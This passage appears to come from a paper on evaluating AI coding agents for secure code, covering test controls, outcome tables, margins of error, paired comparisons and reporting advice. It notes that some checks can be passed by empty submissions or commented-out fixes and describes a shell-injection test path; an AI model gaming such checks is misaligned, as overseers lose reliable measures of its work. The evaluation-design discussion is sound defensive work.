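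The central rule is that the functional and security tests must reach the program through the same entry point. One task concerns a Java service that attaches storage drives by running the system's `mount` command. An insecure version inserts stored file paths directly into a shell command, so a path that ends in `; echo` and a marker runs a second command. The security tests save such a path and then trigger a mount. A service that rejected every mount request would resist the attack but fail the functional tests, which use the same feature.

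Several controls check the tests themselves:

- The functional suite has to pass on the original vulnerable code, while the security suite has to fail on it.
- Both suites have to pass on the fixed code.
- The security suite has to fail on vulnerable code that contains the lines of the fix as comments. One existing test suite passed such a program after a single added comment.
- Both suites have to fail when an agent submits nothing.

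The last control is an empty submission, the equivalent of the empty function. It earned no credit on 754 of 762 candidate tasks. In most of the other eight, the service couldn't start without the missing code, so no attack could succeed. Wu, Ge and colleagues dropped the vulnerabilities those tasks came from. They also write that an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test, but their own control runs contradict this.

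They publish the count for every outcome, including runs that produced no result. These are the counts for three of the six agents, out of 450 tasks each:

| Agent | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Secure but doesn't work | Neither | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 113 | 297 | 1 | 39 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81 | 250 | 6 | 112 | 1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 74 | 337 | 8 | 29 | 2 |

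DeepSeek and Kimi have similar joint rates for different reasons. DeepSeek wrote far more code that didn't work, while Kimi's code worked slightly more often than Claude's but was more often open to attack. Across all six agents, only 40 of 2,700 attempts were secure but broken. The strength of the models and the shared entry point probably each explain part of that low number.

Separate counts also make clear what a headline figure measures. In the abstract of their audit, Tessa and colleagues report that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. Those multiples match CodeQL's secure rate divided by the test pass rate, which is 98.5 over 13.3 for PromSec and 64.8 over 3.0 for SafeCoder. Many of the programs that failed the tests were broken, so the ratio combines missed vulnerabilities with code that doesn't run.

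LSCBench discloses its own conflict of interest. Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and task descriptions and was also one of the six agents tested. LSCBench reports no sign that this gave the model an advantage, since it ranked in the middle.

### How far a score can move by chance

A benchmark is a sample of all the tasks that a model might face, so its score has a margin of error. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the usual 95 percent interval is:

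```
p ± 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

With a joint rate of 0.6 on 164 tasks, the size of Yao and colleagues' SecCodePLT+ test set, this gives 0.6 ± 0.075, or 52.5 to 67.5 percent. The margins for other test sets at the same joint rate are:

| Test set | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Python only | 25 | ± 19 points |
| SafeSQL | 85 | ± 10 points |
| CWEval, all languages | 119 | ± 9 points |
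| SecCodePLT+ | 164 | ± 7.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Generating more answers to the same tasks reduces the noise in each task's result but doesn't make the tasks more representative.

Related tasks also add less information than the same number of independent ones. LSCBench's 450 tasks are three versions each of 150 vulnerabilities, and Claude Fable 5 secured all three versions of 18 of them. If the versions were independent, the expected number would be two or three. Allowing for this, the 450 tasks give about as much information as 217 independent ones, and the margin of error on its joint rate of 25.1 percent is 5.8 points instead of 4.0. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, 113 tasks to 111, is therefore too small to show which model is better.

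Small tests can also miss real improvements. Farinha calculated that a comparison on 28 tasks had only a 14 percent chance of detecting a 12.5-point gain in the joint rate.

### Comparing models task by task

The margin of error for a single score overstates the uncertainty of a comparison when both models attempt the same tasks, because some tasks are easy for both and others are too hard for both. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't can show which is better. If the models are equally good, each of those tasks is equally likely to have been solved by either one. McNemar's test calculates how surprising the actual split would be in that case.

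Suppose Model A succeeds on 98 of 164 tasks and Model B on 108. Here are two ways this could happen:

| Solved by both | Only by A | Only by B | By neither | Probability of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2 | 12 | 54 | 1.3% |
| 68 | 30 | 40 | 26 | 28% |

The totals are identical, but only the first result is good evidence that Model B is better. Readers can't tell the two cases apart unless researchers publish the result for each task.

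This affects the conflicting SafeCoder results. On SecCodePLT+ with the 7-billion-parameter model, the joint count rose from 18 to 23. Even if SafeCoder gained five programs and lost none, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance would be about 6 percent, so the improvement can't meet the usual 5 percent standard. Yao and colleagues report only the totals, so we can't tell whether the fall on SafeSQL, from 50 to 37, meets it. It would if SafeCoder lost 20 programs and gained 7, but not if it lost 30 and gained 17.

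A study with many scores also needs to name the main one before the experiment. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 percent level. Researchers who choose the main score afterwards can also pick the kind that favors their method, as the CodeLlama results above would allow. Farinha had named the joint rate beforehand, and so had to report that it didn't improve significantly, although the secure rate did.

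### What this would cost

The most serious objection to stricter reporting is the work that good tests require. Evaluation needs far fewer tasks than training, but each one needs expert attention. Reviewing each LSCBench vulnerability took 20 to 45 minutes, a total of 50 to 113 hours for the final 150, not counting the time spent writing tests. A small group can't do this for every paper, but it can use a benchmark that someone else has already checked.

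Repeated training also takes a lot of compute, which every group has to spend again. Le and colleagues' comparison of security rewards took 36 training runs with only three seeds per setting, and three seeds give only a rough estimate. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs estimate the average to within about 5 points and five runs to within about 2.5. For large models, even three runs may be unrealistic. A researcher could then repeat only the untrained model's evaluation and the main method's training, or repeat the whole comparison on a smaller model. In either case, they could avoid ranking methods that differ by a point or two.

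The remaining items take little money or work. Farinha's three BaxBench experiments, with 252 programs in all, cost about 62 dollars to run. Publishing outcome counts and task-by-task results takes almost no extra work, because researchers already need them to calculate the scores they report.

### What to report

- **Outcome counts.** Give all four outcomes for the same set of programs, with refusals and missing results listed separately.
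- **The untrained model.** Give the same counts for the model before training, with the same tasks and prompt. For any baseline method, state who trained it and on which data.
- **The source of the reward.** Name every check that supplied a reward and every check that graded the result, including any language model. Liu and colleagues, for example, removed training prompts that overlapped with the test tasks, but CodeGuru both rewarded PurpCode and graded it on CyberSecEval.
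- **Held-out results.** Report each benchmark separately, using tasks and checks that played no part in training, and name the main measure in advance.
- **Several seeds.** Give the result of every run, not just the average, and publish results for individual tasks so that others can make paired comparisons.
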